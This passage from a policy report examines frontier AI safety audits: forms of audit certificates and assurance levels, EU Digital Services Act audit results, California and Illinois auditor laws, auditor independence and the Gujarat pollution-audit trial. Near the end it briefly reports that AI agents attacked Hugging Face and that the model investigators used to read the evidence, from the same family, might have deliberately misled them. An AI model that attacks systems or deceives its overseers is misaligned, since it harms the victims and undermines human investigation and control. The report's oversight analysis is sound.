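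Under a simple rule that any new model voids the certificate, Northmere's would be worthless almost at once. The company releases a model about every three months, and the auditor signs in March for a period that ended in December, so a fifth model may be on sale before the ink is dry. It makes more sense to treat different events differently:

- A new model is outside the certificate from the day of its release, but the certificate remains good for the older models.
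- A material change to the framework, the removal of a safeguard or a serious incident makes the certificate out of date. The conclusion about 2028 is still true, but it no longer tells a customer much about the company today.
- Forged logs, a hidden model or an undisclosed conflict of interest undermines the conclusion itself, and the auditor should withdraw it.

The auditor can learn of most of these events only if the contract requires the developer to report them. The auditor also needs a public register of certificates, since a customer holding a copy from March has no other easy way to find out that the auditor withdrew it in June. Even if none of these events occurs, the certificate should expire about when the next one is due.

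### Four possible conclusions

Accountants distinguish four conclusions, and AI auditors can borrow them. The right-hand column shows what would have led Northmere's auditor to each.

| Conclusion | Meaning | Northmere's case |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | The developer complied in every material respect | The August hacking test ended before the release |
| Qualified | The developer complied, except for a specific and contained failure | The test ended three days late because of an honest mistake |
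| Adverse | The failures were so serious or widespread that the developer did not comply | The release manager knew that the test was unfinished |
| None possible, called a disclaimer of opinion | The auditor couldn't get enough evidence to judge | Northmere kept no test logs for any model |

The Illinois act does not use these terms. Its test is whether the developer "substantially complied", and a qualified conclusion naturally suits a developer that did so with one material deviation. An auditor can also qualify a conclusion when missing evidence affects only one part of the audit.

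Auditors should be especially careful with disclaimers, which can sound neutral. If Northmere lost its logs in a fire, "no conclusion" would be fair. But if it had no good reason for refusing to hand them over, the auditor should count the refusal against it instead of issuing a disclaimer.

Each conclusion also depends on the level of assurance. With reasonable assurance, the auditor writes something like "In our opinion, Northmere complied." The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which sets out the detailed rules for Digital Services Act audits, defines this level as "high but not absolute".

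With limited assurance, the auditor writes something like "Nothing came to our attention that causes us to believe Northmere did not comply." An auditor who read a few documents and asked a few questions could honestly sign that sentence. Readers who don't know the convention may even take it as the stronger statement, as if the auditor had searched everywhere and found nothing. A certificate with limited assurance should therefore include a plain sentence such as "We did much less work than a full audit requires."

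Brundage and colleagues give sample conclusions for their levels. At AAL-2, for example, the auditor reports having reproduced the company's tests of a model's abilities and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure for one release. This is a good pattern because it tells readers what the auditor did. Elsewhere they suggest that an auditor might agree with a company that the risk from its models is currently low. An auditor who had checked only compliance, as in Illinois, would have no basis for signing that conclusion.

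### What European auditors have concluded

The Digital Services Act is the closest large-scale precedent. It requires technology companies whose platforms have more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for yearly outside audits against broad duties to assess and reduce risk. For each duty, the auditor must conclude "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative".

The middle category is still a pass. An auditor uses it, for instance, when a platform has met its own benchmarks but the auditor has remarks about them. Under the European Commission's rules, auditors must base their criteria on the benchmarks that the platform supplies, so they can use this category to point out that a benchmark is too easy. Frontier AI auditors face the same problem with frameworks that developers write themselves, and could use such a category to warn readers about a vague promise without having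 to report a violation.

These rules have no separate category for a qualified conclusion. The YouTube audit report that Google (2024) published labels some results "Partial compliance (negative – except for)". Northmere's late test would probably count as negative, with a note that the failure lasted only from August 15 to 18. An American accountant might call the same facts a qualified pass, so anyone comparing certificates from different places needs to check the categories first.

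Overall opinions have been mostly negative. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* reports that 18 of the 19 audit reports in the first round, in 2024, contained negative conclusions. The exception was Wikipedia's. In the second round, 19 of the 21 platforms whose reports had come out received a negative opinion. Stripchat's opinion was positive, and Snapchat's was positive with comments.

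The results for individual duties look much better:

| Conclusions on individual duties | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

These figures come from KPMG (2026), an accounting firm that carries out some of the audits. The overall opinions alone make it look as if almost every platform failed, while a count of duties makes compliance look nearly complete. An auditor who combines many duties into one result has to explain the method in the certificate.

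The table is weak evidence for the measurable improvement in compliance that Compact reports between the rounds, though the improvement may be real. Four platforms were new in the second round. The three percentages also add up to 100 in both years, so they appear to leave out duties on which the auditor gave no conclusion. If so, a duty that moved from "negative" to "no conclusion" would improve the score.

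X's audits show how this can happen. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reviewed all 19 first-round audit reports under the EU's Digital Services Act, looking at the law's most important duties, assessing and reducing risks to society. Only X received negative conclusions on them. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, found among other things that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation system affected these risks. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations and hired another firm, BDO, for the second round. BDO gave no conclusion on duties that the European Commission was investigating.

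BDO was following guidance from an industry group of auditors, who argue that the Commission may hold evidence they haven't seen. AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok had received disclaimers for the same reason in the first round. Albert suspects the auditors are really worried about liability if the Commission later disagrees with them. The disclaimers left readers with no conclusion on the duties where there was already reason to suspect a problem.

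Illinois could easily end up in the same position if its attorney general investigates a developer during an audit year. A rule on certificates should bar auditors from withholding a conclusion solely because of an official investigation. The auditor can always write that the conclusion rests on the evidence available.

Most of the positive conclusions on societal risk were also narrower than they sounded. Albert found that auditors largely checked whether a platform had a documented process and had linked each risk to a countermeasure. In at least three cases, they recommended a clearer policy on when a new feature needs its own risk assessment, but did not say whether any particular feature should have had one. A frontier AI auditor could similarly certify that a developer has a procedure for pausing a release without asking whether the developer should have paused one.

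Auditors can be bolder. In the third round of reports, FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*). FTI rejected Pornhub's argument that age checks across the whole site would push people to less safe alternatives. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on child protection had given auditors something firmer to judge against. No government has issued comparable guidance on, say, how well a frontier model must resist requests for help with a weapon.

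### A single date or a whole period

A certificate can describe a company on one day or over a period. SOC 2 reports, in which American accountants assess a company's controls over security and related matters, come in both forms. In a Type 1 report, the auditor judges whether the controls were well designed on a particular date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether they worked throughout a period, often three months to a year, and lists the tests and any exceptions.

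A Type 1 auditor examining Northmere on December 31, 2028 would have found a sound control, because its release software read the test log directly on that date. A Type 2 auditor would have found that for most of the year the software accepted a ticked box instead, and that the box was wrongly ticked in August.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organization uses to manage its AI. A certification body examines this management system and, if it meets the standard, issues a certificate that normally lasts three years, with checks at least once a year. The company is expected to keep the system running during that time. The certificate helps a customer judge whether a supplier takes AI management seriously, but it doesn't certify that any particular model is safe or that the company kept every promise in its safety framework.

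Compliance with a framework depends on what a company did, so the main conclusion should cover a period. That period should normally be a full year because releases are infrequent. An audit covering only three months at Northmere could miss August. Customers also want to know whether the company fixed the problem, so the auditor can add a sentence about the last day of the period, such as "On December 31, the corrected release check was working."

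Companies often call themselves "SOC 2 certified", although SOC 2 produces an auditor's report, not a certificate. It also pairs the auditor's opinion with a written statement by the company's management about its own controls, a feature worth copying. X (2025) published its second European audit in a similar format, with the auditor's report followed by a management statement and a list of tests and results. The officer's statement in SB 1047 could have served the same purpose. A developer in Illinois could still provide such a statement voluntarily, which would make it harder for senior managers to claim later that they had never read the framework.

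### Two certificates for Northmere

These two certificates cover the same company, year and audit. The letters mark where they differ. Like Northmere, Lakeshore Assurance and its lead auditor are fictional.

The first one overclaims:

> **Certificate of AI Safety**
>
> Lakeshore Assurance certifies that Northmere's AI models are safe (a) and fully comply with Illinois law (b). In a comprehensive independent audit (c), our experts found no significant problems (d). Northmere is certified for 2029 (e).
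>
> Lakeshore Assurance LLP (f)

The second is defensible:

> **Certificate of compliance: Northmere Inc., January 1 to December 31, 2028** (e)
>
> We audited whether Northmere complied with Section 10 of the Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (b), which includes the duty to follow its own safety framework. We did not assess whether its models are safe or whether the framework is strict enough (a).
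>
> In our opinion, Northmere substantially complied, with one material deviation (d). It released its August model three days before finishing a hacking test that the framework required first. Its public report on that model wrongly stated that the tests were complete, and Northmere corrected this in October. It has also repaired the release check that failed. We give no opinion on whether the incorrect statement broke the law.
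>
> The audit covered the models released on February 22, May 17, August 15 and November 14. Northmere changed its framework on June 12, so we applied the version in force on each release date.
>
> We worked to reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute (c). We checked test and release records for all four models. We also checked a random sample of 60 serious alarms and found no late investigations, which leaves open a failure rate of up to about 5%. We did not examine model weights or training data. We did not audit incident reporting, the yearly disclosure statement or whistleblower protection (b).
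>
> This certificate does not cover later models. It expires on March 31, 2030. Our public register will show if we withdraw it or a change at Northmere makes it out of date (e).
>
> Signed on March 5, 2029 by Ruth Kessler, lead auditor, for Lakeshore Assurance LLP (f). Our full report explains our definitions and methods.

| Mark | What is wrong with the first certificate |
|---|---|
| (a) | The auditor checked whether Northmere kept its promises, and nobody has agreed on how safe a frontier model must be |
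| (b) | The audit covered one section of one Illinois law |
| (c) | "Comprehensive" is not a level of assurance, and it hides the sampling and the evidence that the auditor did not examine |
| (d) | The auditor did find a significant problem, and customers used the August model before anyone had its final test result |
| (e) | The evidence is from 2028 and can't show what Northmere will do in 2029 |
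| (f) | No person has signed, and there is no date after which readers know that the auditor stopped looking |

Northmere would also take a risk by posting the first certificate on its website, because the Illinois General Assembly's ban on misleading statements would apply. Northmere could not easily rely on the good-faith exemption after reading an audit report that described the late test. The ban applies to developers, so an auditor who wrote the misleading words could be held responsible only under some other rule.

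Even the second certificate cannot rule out a clever fraud. Kessler might still have signed it if Northmere had secretly trained a fifth model and kept it out of its billing system and public reports.

### Whether a short certificate misleads people

Many people will take a certificate from an independent auditor as proof that a product is safe. The second certificate's opening paragraph states that it is not, but a salesperson can leave that paragraph out, and a headline may include little more than "Northmere passes AI audit." People may then trust the company more than they would have without an audit, and a customer who would have run their own tests might skip them. California's legislators evidently worried about a similar misreading. AB 1405 requires the state's website to disclose prominently that registering an auditor doesn't mean California endorses it.

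The European audits somewhat support this worry. Scott and Jahangir point out that the Digital Services Act documents don't address whether companies are keeping their users safe, yet a "positive" conclusion on a duty to reduce risk sounds like a finding that they are. Frontier AI audits could mislead people more, because most customers know much less about how a model might help someone build a weapon than about what they see on a social network.

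Hardly anyone reads full audit reports, which critics of certificates would like published instead. X's second European audit runs to 86 pages. Scott and Jahangir call these documents legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand, and their publication, Tech Policy Press, built an AI research tool to help people search them. The tool can miss passages that use different words from the search. An Illinois report will also have redactions and discuss tests that few readers have heard of.

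Somebody will therefore summarize the report. The Illinois act gives this job to the developer and doesn't require the auditor to approve the summary. Northmere's communications staff could produce something close to the first certificate, with the late test reduced to "one opportunity for improvement". Brundage and colleagues propose that the auditor attest that any such summary is fair, but it would be simpler to have the auditor write it.

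A good reason to have certificates, despite the risk of false reassurance, is that most people won't read the full report. They will see either a page written by the auditor or one written by the developer. The full report would be better than a certificate if the public read it carefully.

The form of the certificate can reduce the risk. It should have no seal or logo, because a company can put a seal on its packaging without the surrounding text. The title should use the word "compliance", not "safety". The contract should let the developer reproduce the certificate only in full and with a link to the report.

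Before adopting a standard form, a state should also test it on ordinary readers. It could show a few hundred people the draft certificate and ask whether the auditor had found the company's models safe. If many answered yes, the form would need rewriting.

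## Deciding who may audit and who pays them

Ruth Kessler's certificate for Northmere is useful only if she was able to spot the late hacking test and free to report it. A state can keep out unqualified auditors by controlling who may do the work. Protecting a good auditor's independence is harder because Northmere, like the real developers the Illinois law will cover, chooses and pays its own auditor. Lawmakers have so far done much more to regulate who may audit than who pays them.

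### Four ways to control entry

| Method | Who judges the auditor | When | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| General competence test | The developer | When it hires | Illinois |
| Compulsory register | A state agency, but only on conduct | After a complaint | AB 1405, California |
| State designation | A state agency, on expertise and independence | Before the auditor gets the title | SB 813, California |
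| Inspection | Inspectors who reopen finished audits | Every year or every few years | The US board that oversees company auditors |

Under the Illinois test, the auditor must be an independent outsider with the skill to do the work, but doesn't need a license or a place on a state list. This costs the state almost nothing and lets a biosecurity laboratory compete with an accounting firm from the first day. But the developer applies the test. Its competence requirement should rule out the next-door neighbor Senator Curran worried about, but the developer could still choose a consultancy that is just competent enough and known for being easy to work with. Outsiders can judge the choice only afterwards, from the names and conflicts of interest listed in the report.

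### California's compulsory register

AB 1405 applies to any "covered AI audit", meaning a check of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs to comply with state law. A review of whether a developer follows its safety framework would count, since California law requires developers to follow their frameworks. An audit done only for Illinois probably would not, because "state law" in a California statute normally means California's own. Illinois has the country's only compulsory frontier audit, so that audit could take place in San Francisco without a registered auditor.

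A law firm's summary on Mondaq lists what an auditor must give the Government Operations Agency in order to register:

- its business name and contact details;
- the California laws under which it carries out audits;
- any relevant certifications or accreditations;
- a description of its services;
- a standard operating procedure that refers to recognized standards, such as those of the International Organization for Standardization.

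Registered auditors must pay an annual fee, report important changes within 90 days, keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, and show their registration number in advertisements. These duties make auditors traceable but don't test their skill. A firm that has never examined a frontier model could register by writing a credible procedure.

The rules on independence are stricter. A registered auditor may not:

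- carry out an audit if it has a financial, business, employment or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity;
- evaluate its own earlier work;
- assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the developer for the subject of the audit;
- seek, negotiate or accept a job with the developer while taking part in the audit.

Licensed accountants and accounting firms are exempt from some of the reporting and independence rules if they meet certain conditions, such as being in good standing with the California Board of Accountancy. The exemption is presumably meant to spare them two sets of rules on the same subject. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the AI audit law, it must notify the board, which investigates and reports back. The board knows how to recognize an accountant who has a stake in a client, but it has less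 experience with one who, for example, accepted a safety test without noticing that staff had run it on the wrong version of the model.

Enforcement starts mainly with complaints. According to the official digest published by CalMatters, members of the public can report misconduct through the registry's website, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor and refer the case to the attorney general. Few people outside an audit will see enough evidence to complain, so the best source of complaints is probably the auditor's own staff. The law forbids a registered auditor to silence or punish employees for specified kinds of whistleblowing.

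The agency estimated that running the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' analysis of a 2025 version of the bill, *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). If only 20 auditors registered and their fees had to cover the lower figure, each would pay $250,000 a year. The actual fee could be far lower because the law covers audits of every kind of AI system, so more auditors may register, and because the estimate also assumed money from the state's general budget.

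### State designation

SB 813 creates a voluntary tier of auditors called independent verification organizations (IVOs). GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) defines an IVO as an AI auditor that the state has designated as having shown expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing assessment methods. An applicant must describe its qualifications and the benchmarks, technologies and methods it proposes to use.

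The agency has to write the detailed criteria, and in doing so must consider whether an IVO:

- can assess the risks of a working AI system and explain the basis for its assessment;
- employs or hires people with enough technical expertise;
- manages its conflicts of interest and keeps financial relationships from affecting its judgment;
- is independent of the developer's management and control.

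An IVO may accept payment from the company it assesses at reasonable market rates, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. The law thus permits developers to choose and pay their own assessors, and forbids only the most blatant form of this conflict of interest.

The agency must also set up procedures for suspending or ending a designation. They must take account of failures to follow standards, material misrepresentations, conflicts of interest, poor records, conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity or competence, and cybersecurity lapses. Including cybersecurity is sensible because an IVO that loses a developer's secrets could itself cause a catastrophe. Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature a yearly report on its methods and on changes in its funding or governance that bear on its independence.

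Designation tests expertise, so a customer learns more from it than from a registration number. But California has not told IVOs how safe a model should be. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have created a state commission to publish minimum compliance standards and more demanding safety standards. The final law has no commission and gives an existing agency the narrower job of setting criteria for the auditors. Two excellent IVOs could therefore judge the same model by different standards.

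Another risk is that the industry will shape the criteria. The agency must convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies as well as AI safety experts. The engineers know things that the state doesn't, and competition may stop them from agreeing on rules that suit just one company. But they could still agree on rules that suit all their companies, such as keeping audits short.

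### Inspecting the auditors

Registration and designation happen before anyone has seen the auditor do the job. The United States also checks financial auditors' work afterwards. In 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which registers the firms that audit listed companies and inspects their work. Inspectors visit a firm every year if it audits more than 100 listed companies, and at least every three years otherwise. They select some of its audits, read the working papers and decide whether the auditor had enough evidence to sign. The board can fine a firm or ban it.

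Even experienced auditors at well-known firms often fail this check. In its 2023 inspections, the board found that in 46% of the audits it reviewed, the auditor had signed without enough evidence for some part of the opinion. All of those firms had met the profession's entry requirements. Inspectors pick many of the audits they review because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

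Frontier AI has no such inspector. At Northmere, an inspector could reopen Kessler's file, draw a fresh sample of alarms and recheck the test logs against the release dates. It could also ask why she called the August deviation material but still found substantial compliance. With perhaps half a dozen developers to audit each year, a small team could inspect every audit rather than a sample. Inspectors would also gradually collect examples of good and bad work, which a new profession badly needs.

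### California's dates, and what it may do next

Governor Newsom sped up implementation of the two California laws nine days after signing them. Summaries differ on the new date for the registry, and the law firm's article on Mondaq gives both May 1, 2027 and December 1, 2027. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) confirms the December date. The May deadline applies only to the section of the Government Code on IVOs.

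| Step | Deadline in the law | Deadline in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Publish criteria and procedures for IVOs | January 1, 2028 | May 1, 2027 |
| Open the registry of AI auditors | January 1, 2029 | December 1, 2027 |
| Ban on unregistered auditors begins | January 1, 2029 | No change |

Auditors will therefore have 13 months to register before the ban begins, if the agency keeps to the order. The order doesn't set a date for naming the first IVO.

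The order also gave the agency until November 16, 2026 to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws, in consultation with national experts. The agency was to consider requiring large developers to have IVOs on site for periodic audits. It was also to consider compulsory verification of safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments, under standards that an IVO had judged adequate.

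The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, firmly favors compulsory verification. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists independent testing and verification throughout a model's training, development and deployment. The state would set the baseline standards instead of relying on an IVO's judgment, as the order proposed. This is an improvement because a company could otherwise have chosen its standard by choosing its auditor. The agency wrote the report after consulting the state's emergency services office and four outside experts, Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich.

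IVOs would need a license. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* explains that they would turn the state's standards into test procedures, assess developers continuously, get sufficient access to models and give regulators their unredacted findings. An IVO could do much of this without basing staff permanently in the developer's office. The duty to share unredacted findings may matter more than where assessors work, since it would stop a developer from hiding a bad result from the state by calling it confidential.

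The report also addresses the question that SB 813 avoided. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists a recommendation that the state consider assigning auditors itself instead of having AI companies hire them. Another recommendation would fund CalCompute, a public cloud computing project, with a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors. The surcharge would tax thorough audits, since a developer that bought more auditing would pay more. A levy on revenue would raise the same money without that effect.

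None of this is law yet. California legislators can introduce new bills from December 7, 2026, and governor-elect Xavier Becerra takes office in January. He has promised quick action on incident reporting and shutdown powers, but assigning auditors is likely to meet more resistance. New York is considering a similar step, a second version of its AI safety law that would require independent audits by state-licensed auditors, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

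### When the audited company picks and pays

A company that chooses its auditor can replace one that writes unfavorable reports, and the auditor can work this out without being threatened. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories so that the laboratories will keep working with them.

Some invented figures show how strong the incentive can be. Suppose Lakeshore, Kessler's firm, makes a profit of $400,000 a year from Northmere and hopes to keep the client for five more years. If a bad report raises the chance of losing the client at once by 40 percentage points, its expected cost to Lakeshore is:

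0.4 × 5 × $400,000 = $800,000

A soft report hurts Lakeshore only if someone finds out. If the chance of that is 2%, the fine and the damage to its reputation would have to exceed $40 million ($800,000 ÷ 0.02) for honesty to pay better. If inspectors raised the chance to 20%, the threshold would fall to $4 million.

Most auditors are more honest than this arithmetic assumes. The pressure rarely makes them lie outright, but it can affect many small judgments, such as whether a late test is "material" or whether to insist on a fifteenth interview. SB 813's ban on payment by results does not remove this pressure, because the developer can pay this year's fee in full and hire another auditor next year.

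The problem is worse in frontier AI because there are so few developers to audit. A large accounting firm has thousands of clients, so losing one does it little harm. An auditor of frontier AI has only a handful of possible clients, and if one finds it difficult, the others may all hear about it. X replaced FTI Consulting as its auditor after a negative European audit. X may have had other reasons, but the change could still make other auditors wary of reporting negative findings.

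Who chooses the auditor probably matters more than who pays. A developer that must pay an auditor it can't dismiss has little power over the auditor's conclusion. If the state pays but the developer still chooses the auditor, the auditor has nearly as much reason to please the developer as if the developer were paying.

### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on what happens when these incentives change comes from a study of factory pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomized trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required many industrial plants to hire a private auditor every year to measure their pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The state already set qualifications for auditors and barred them from auditing the same plant for more than three years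 in a row.

The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 plants for a reformed system and left the other 240 under the usual one. The reform made four changes:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- Auditors received their fees from a central pool, not from the plant.
- The fee was the same for every plant, and high enough to cover the cost of a proper audit.
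- Independent engineers went back to a random selection of plants and repeated some of the measurements.

In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more if their readings agreed with the repeated ones.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that they had picked numbers that would pass. Under the reform, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard.

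Some auditors worked in both groups during the trial, and they reported more honestly at the reformed plants. The same people with the same qualifications behaved differently under different incentives, which suggests that a register or a competence test is not enough to secure honest audits.

Plants in the reformed group also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. Gujarat later adopted random assignment for its environmental audits.

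Each reformed plant got all the changes at once, so the trial can't reliably show how much each change contributed. It also took place in an unusually corrupt market. The 80% drop in false reports may not carry over to a market that has few of them, and nobody knows how common they would be in frontier AI. But it would be unwise to assume that AI auditors are immune to incentives that corrupted qualified engineers.

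### Which changes would work for AI

Pooled fees would be the easiest to copy. Developers would pay a levy into a fund that would pay the auditors. If an audit cost $3 million, a company just reaching the Illinois threshold of $500 million in revenue would pay at most 0.6% of its revenue, and less if the levy rose with company size.

Random assignment works well when there are hundreds of plants to audit and many interchangeable auditors, but frontier AI has few developers and few interchangeable auditors. Suppose eight firms qualify, but three have advised Northmere, one lacks a biologist and two are busy. A lottery between the remaining two is still worthwhile because it stops Northmere from rewarding either firm for being lenient. If only one firm remains, the state is assigning the auditor directly, not at random.

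A fixed fee is riskier for AI audits than for smoke measurements. Measuring smoke takes about as long at one chimney as at another, but an AI audit can double in length when the auditor finds that a log is missing. An auditor on a fixed fee would lose money by looking for it. The state could instead fix the hourly rate and let the fund's manager approve extra hours without asking the developer.

Re-checks suit the factual parts of an audit. A second team can read the same logs and should find the same dates, and it can repeat a stored test on the same version of the model. But "substantial compliance" is a judgment, and the team can't measure it again the way an engineer can measure smoke. Bonuses for agreeing with the re-check should therefore depend only on facts. If the bonuses also covered judgments, auditors would try to guess the second team's opinion.

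Re-checks are the change to adopt first because they don't require the state to take over hiring auditors. Illinois could keep its payment system and still have a few experts re-check each year's audits.

### Other ways to choose and pay

| Arrangement | What it changes | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| The state assigns the auditor | The developer can't choose a lenient one | Officials must understand each auditor's skills and conflicts; they may choose badly or play favorites |
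| A levy pays for the audits | The auditor doesn't depend on one company's money | Somebody must set the rate and control spending; developers will lobby to keep it low |
| Developers must change auditors regularly | No auditor can hope to keep a client forever | Each new team has to learn the company's systems; there may be nobody to change to |
| Government staff do the audit | The developer neither chooses nor pays directly | Public salaries must attract scarce experts; governments can apply political pressure |

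Rotation on its own is a weak remedy. Gujarat's three-year limit did not stop its auditors from inventing numbers. An auditor in its first year still wants to be kept on for a second, and one in its last year may want consulting work afterwards. A single fixed term of about four years, which the developer could neither cut short nor renew, would work better if the auditor also could not do other work for the developer for a while afterwards. The auditor would then have time to learn the systems and nothing to gain by pleasing anyone. The state would still need a way to remove an incompetent auditor.

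In American accounting, companies choose and pay their auditors, but a committee of independent directors does the hiring, and the partner in charge must rotate off the audit after five years. Listed companies also pay a levy, roughly in proportion to their market value, that funds the oversight board and its inspectors but not the audits. Such a levy would be a realistic model for a state that wanted to start small.

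A developer in Illinois can do some of this without a new law. Its independent directors could choose the auditor, sign a contract for several years and promise to publish their reasons if they end it early. The auditor would still depend on the developer for payment, but a manager who disliked a draft report could not quietly replace the auditor.

### Public or private auditors

Government auditors would remove the commercial conflict, but they don't have to do all the auditing. In *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compare auditing regimes in nine industries to work out who should audit which parts of advanced AI. They find that the best division of labor depends heavily on the industry and the kind of audit.

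For AI, they recommend that public bodies take a direct part in the most important safety tests, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings. They base this on the scale of the risks, the sensitivity of the information and the high cost of verifying laboratories' claims. For example, when a test measures whether a model can help with biological weapons, the results are dangerous to share and the public would suffer from a mistake. A private firm might also have trouble recovering the cost of doing such a test properly.

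Stein and colleagues would leave checks of governance and security to private auditors under public oversight, because other industries already know how to do them. They would do the same for tests in which the tester can only query the model. The Illinois audit mostly checks governance, so by their reasoning a private auditor is a reasonable choice, but the public oversight is missing.

They suggest that their plan might require hundreds of public auditors in a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the European Union, as nuclear safety and the life sciences do, along with extensive access to models and facilities. One American state would struggle to recruit that many qualified people, because they could work for the developers instead. A few states could share a team, or a state could start with a dozen inspectors who re-check private audits.

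The European Union has tried a smaller form of public involvement. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) describes the EU's scientific panel of 60 independent experts, established on June 1, 2026. The panel can issue an alert about a specific risk from a general-purpose model, which lets the European Commission use its powers of investigation. The experts don't audit anyone, but a developer can't replace them if it dislikes an alert.

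### Hard case: an evaluator with past research contracts

Fernhill, an invented nonprofit, has some of the best specialists in AI hacking. In 2027 Northmere paid it $1.5 million to help design the company's hacking test. Fernhill now wants to do the 2029 audit, which covers that test.

The Illinois law would make Fernhill disclose the contract and explain how it manages the conflict. Fernhill could perhaps comply by having different employees assess the hacking test. AB 1405 is clearer because it bans auditors from evaluating their own earlier work. Under that rule, Fernhill could not judge whether the test was any good, and it would be hard to argue that using different employees would get around the ban. Whether Fernhill could audit the rest of Northmere would depend on whether the old contract "would reasonably be expected" to impair its objectivity, and people will disagree about that.

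Excluding every evaluator that has ever worked for a developer would remove most of the people who understand these models. A workable rule would depend on what the evaluator did for the developer, how recently, and how much of its income came from that work. Fernhill should not audit Northmere if it designed something under audit, if its contract ended less than a year before the start of the audited period, or if it got more than about 5% of its income from Northmere in any recent year. The percentage is a matter of judgment, but a number is easier to enforce than a vague term. Under this rule, Fernhill could not do the 2029 audit, but an evaluator that had once studied Northmere's chatbots for political bias probably could.

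### Hard case: an auditor that depends on free credits

Auditors often need to run a developer's models a lot, which is expensive. METR's investigation of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face used about $400,000 in credits for OpenAI's models, according to The Next Web, and OpenAI provided the credits free. The investigators used them to have a model read the agents' work and more than 70,000 messages.

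A developer can have a legitimate reason to give its auditor free credits. The auditor has to use the developer's systems to examine them, and it would be odd to make a small nonprofit pay the company it is investigating. But a developer that can withdraw the credits halfway through can also stop the investigation. If it might do so after seeing a draft it dislikes, the credits are in effect a payment that depends on the result, which SB 813 forbids IVOs to accept.

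The developer should therefore commit the full amount of credits before work starts, with no right to withdraw them. The auditor should state their value in the report and use them only for that audit. Free credits for an auditor's other research are more like a yearly donation, and an evaluator that has built its whole research program around them would find it hard to offend the donor. A levy-funded pool could pay for that computing time instead.

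Besides money, the Hugging Face case had a problem with the model that did much of the reading. GPT-5.6 Sol belonged to the same family as the agents under investigation, and a version of it had taken part in the attack. The investigators could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. AB 1405's rules cover an auditor's interests and relationships, but its drafters were probably thinking of people and firms. A regulator should also require an auditor that uses AI to read evidence to have a different company's model read part of it, and to have people check a random sample of both models' work.

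### Hard case: staff who hope the developer will hire them

Kessler's youngest colleague, a fictional machine learning specialist, would love to work at Northmere, where she could earn three times as much. She has not applied, but she wants the managers she interviews to like her.

AB 1405 would forbid auditors to seek, negotiate or accept a job with the audited company while taking part in the audit. An earlier version also barred them from joining the company within 12 months of finishing the audit, but legislators dropped that ban. An auditor could therefore hope for a job there during the audit and apply as soon as it ends. The bill is stricter about people moving the other way. A former employee of the company who was responsible for the subject of the audit would have to wait a year before auditing it.

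American law bars an accounting firm from auditing a listed company if the company's chief executive or a top financial officer worked on its audit for that firm in the previous year. A similar rule for frontier AI would make Northmere find a new auditor if it hired Kessler to run its safety team. Such a rule puts the burden on the developer and its audit firm, which are better able to bear it than a young specialist.

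A long ban for everyone may deter talented people the profession needs, because it would close off the best-paid jobs in their field. Twelve months for the lead auditor and anyone who helped to write the conclusions seems a fair compromise. Junior staff could move sooner, but the auditor should require them to report any approach from the developer and have someone else re-check the work of anyone who leaves for it. A specialist who knows that someone else will reread her test logs is less able to favour a future employer.

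## Finding enough auditors: suppliers, costs and how a market forms

Kessler would struggle to replace her young machine learning specialist. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on assessing frontier AI safety at nonprofits and government institutes. Developers can pay these people far more than an auditor can. Whether there are enough of them for the audits that begin in 2028 depends mainly on how deep they go.

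### Who could do the work

No existing kind of organization has everything the job needs.

| Supplier | What it brings | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Large accounting firms | Methods for checking a company against written criteria, many staff, insurance | Experience with frontier models |
| Specialist evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research | Knowledge of how models fail and how developers work | Size, practice in compliance work, distance from developers |
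| Security assessors | Experience in attacking systems and checking controls | Settled methods for AI-specific dangers |
| New institutes and companies | Freedom to design methods for this job | A track record |

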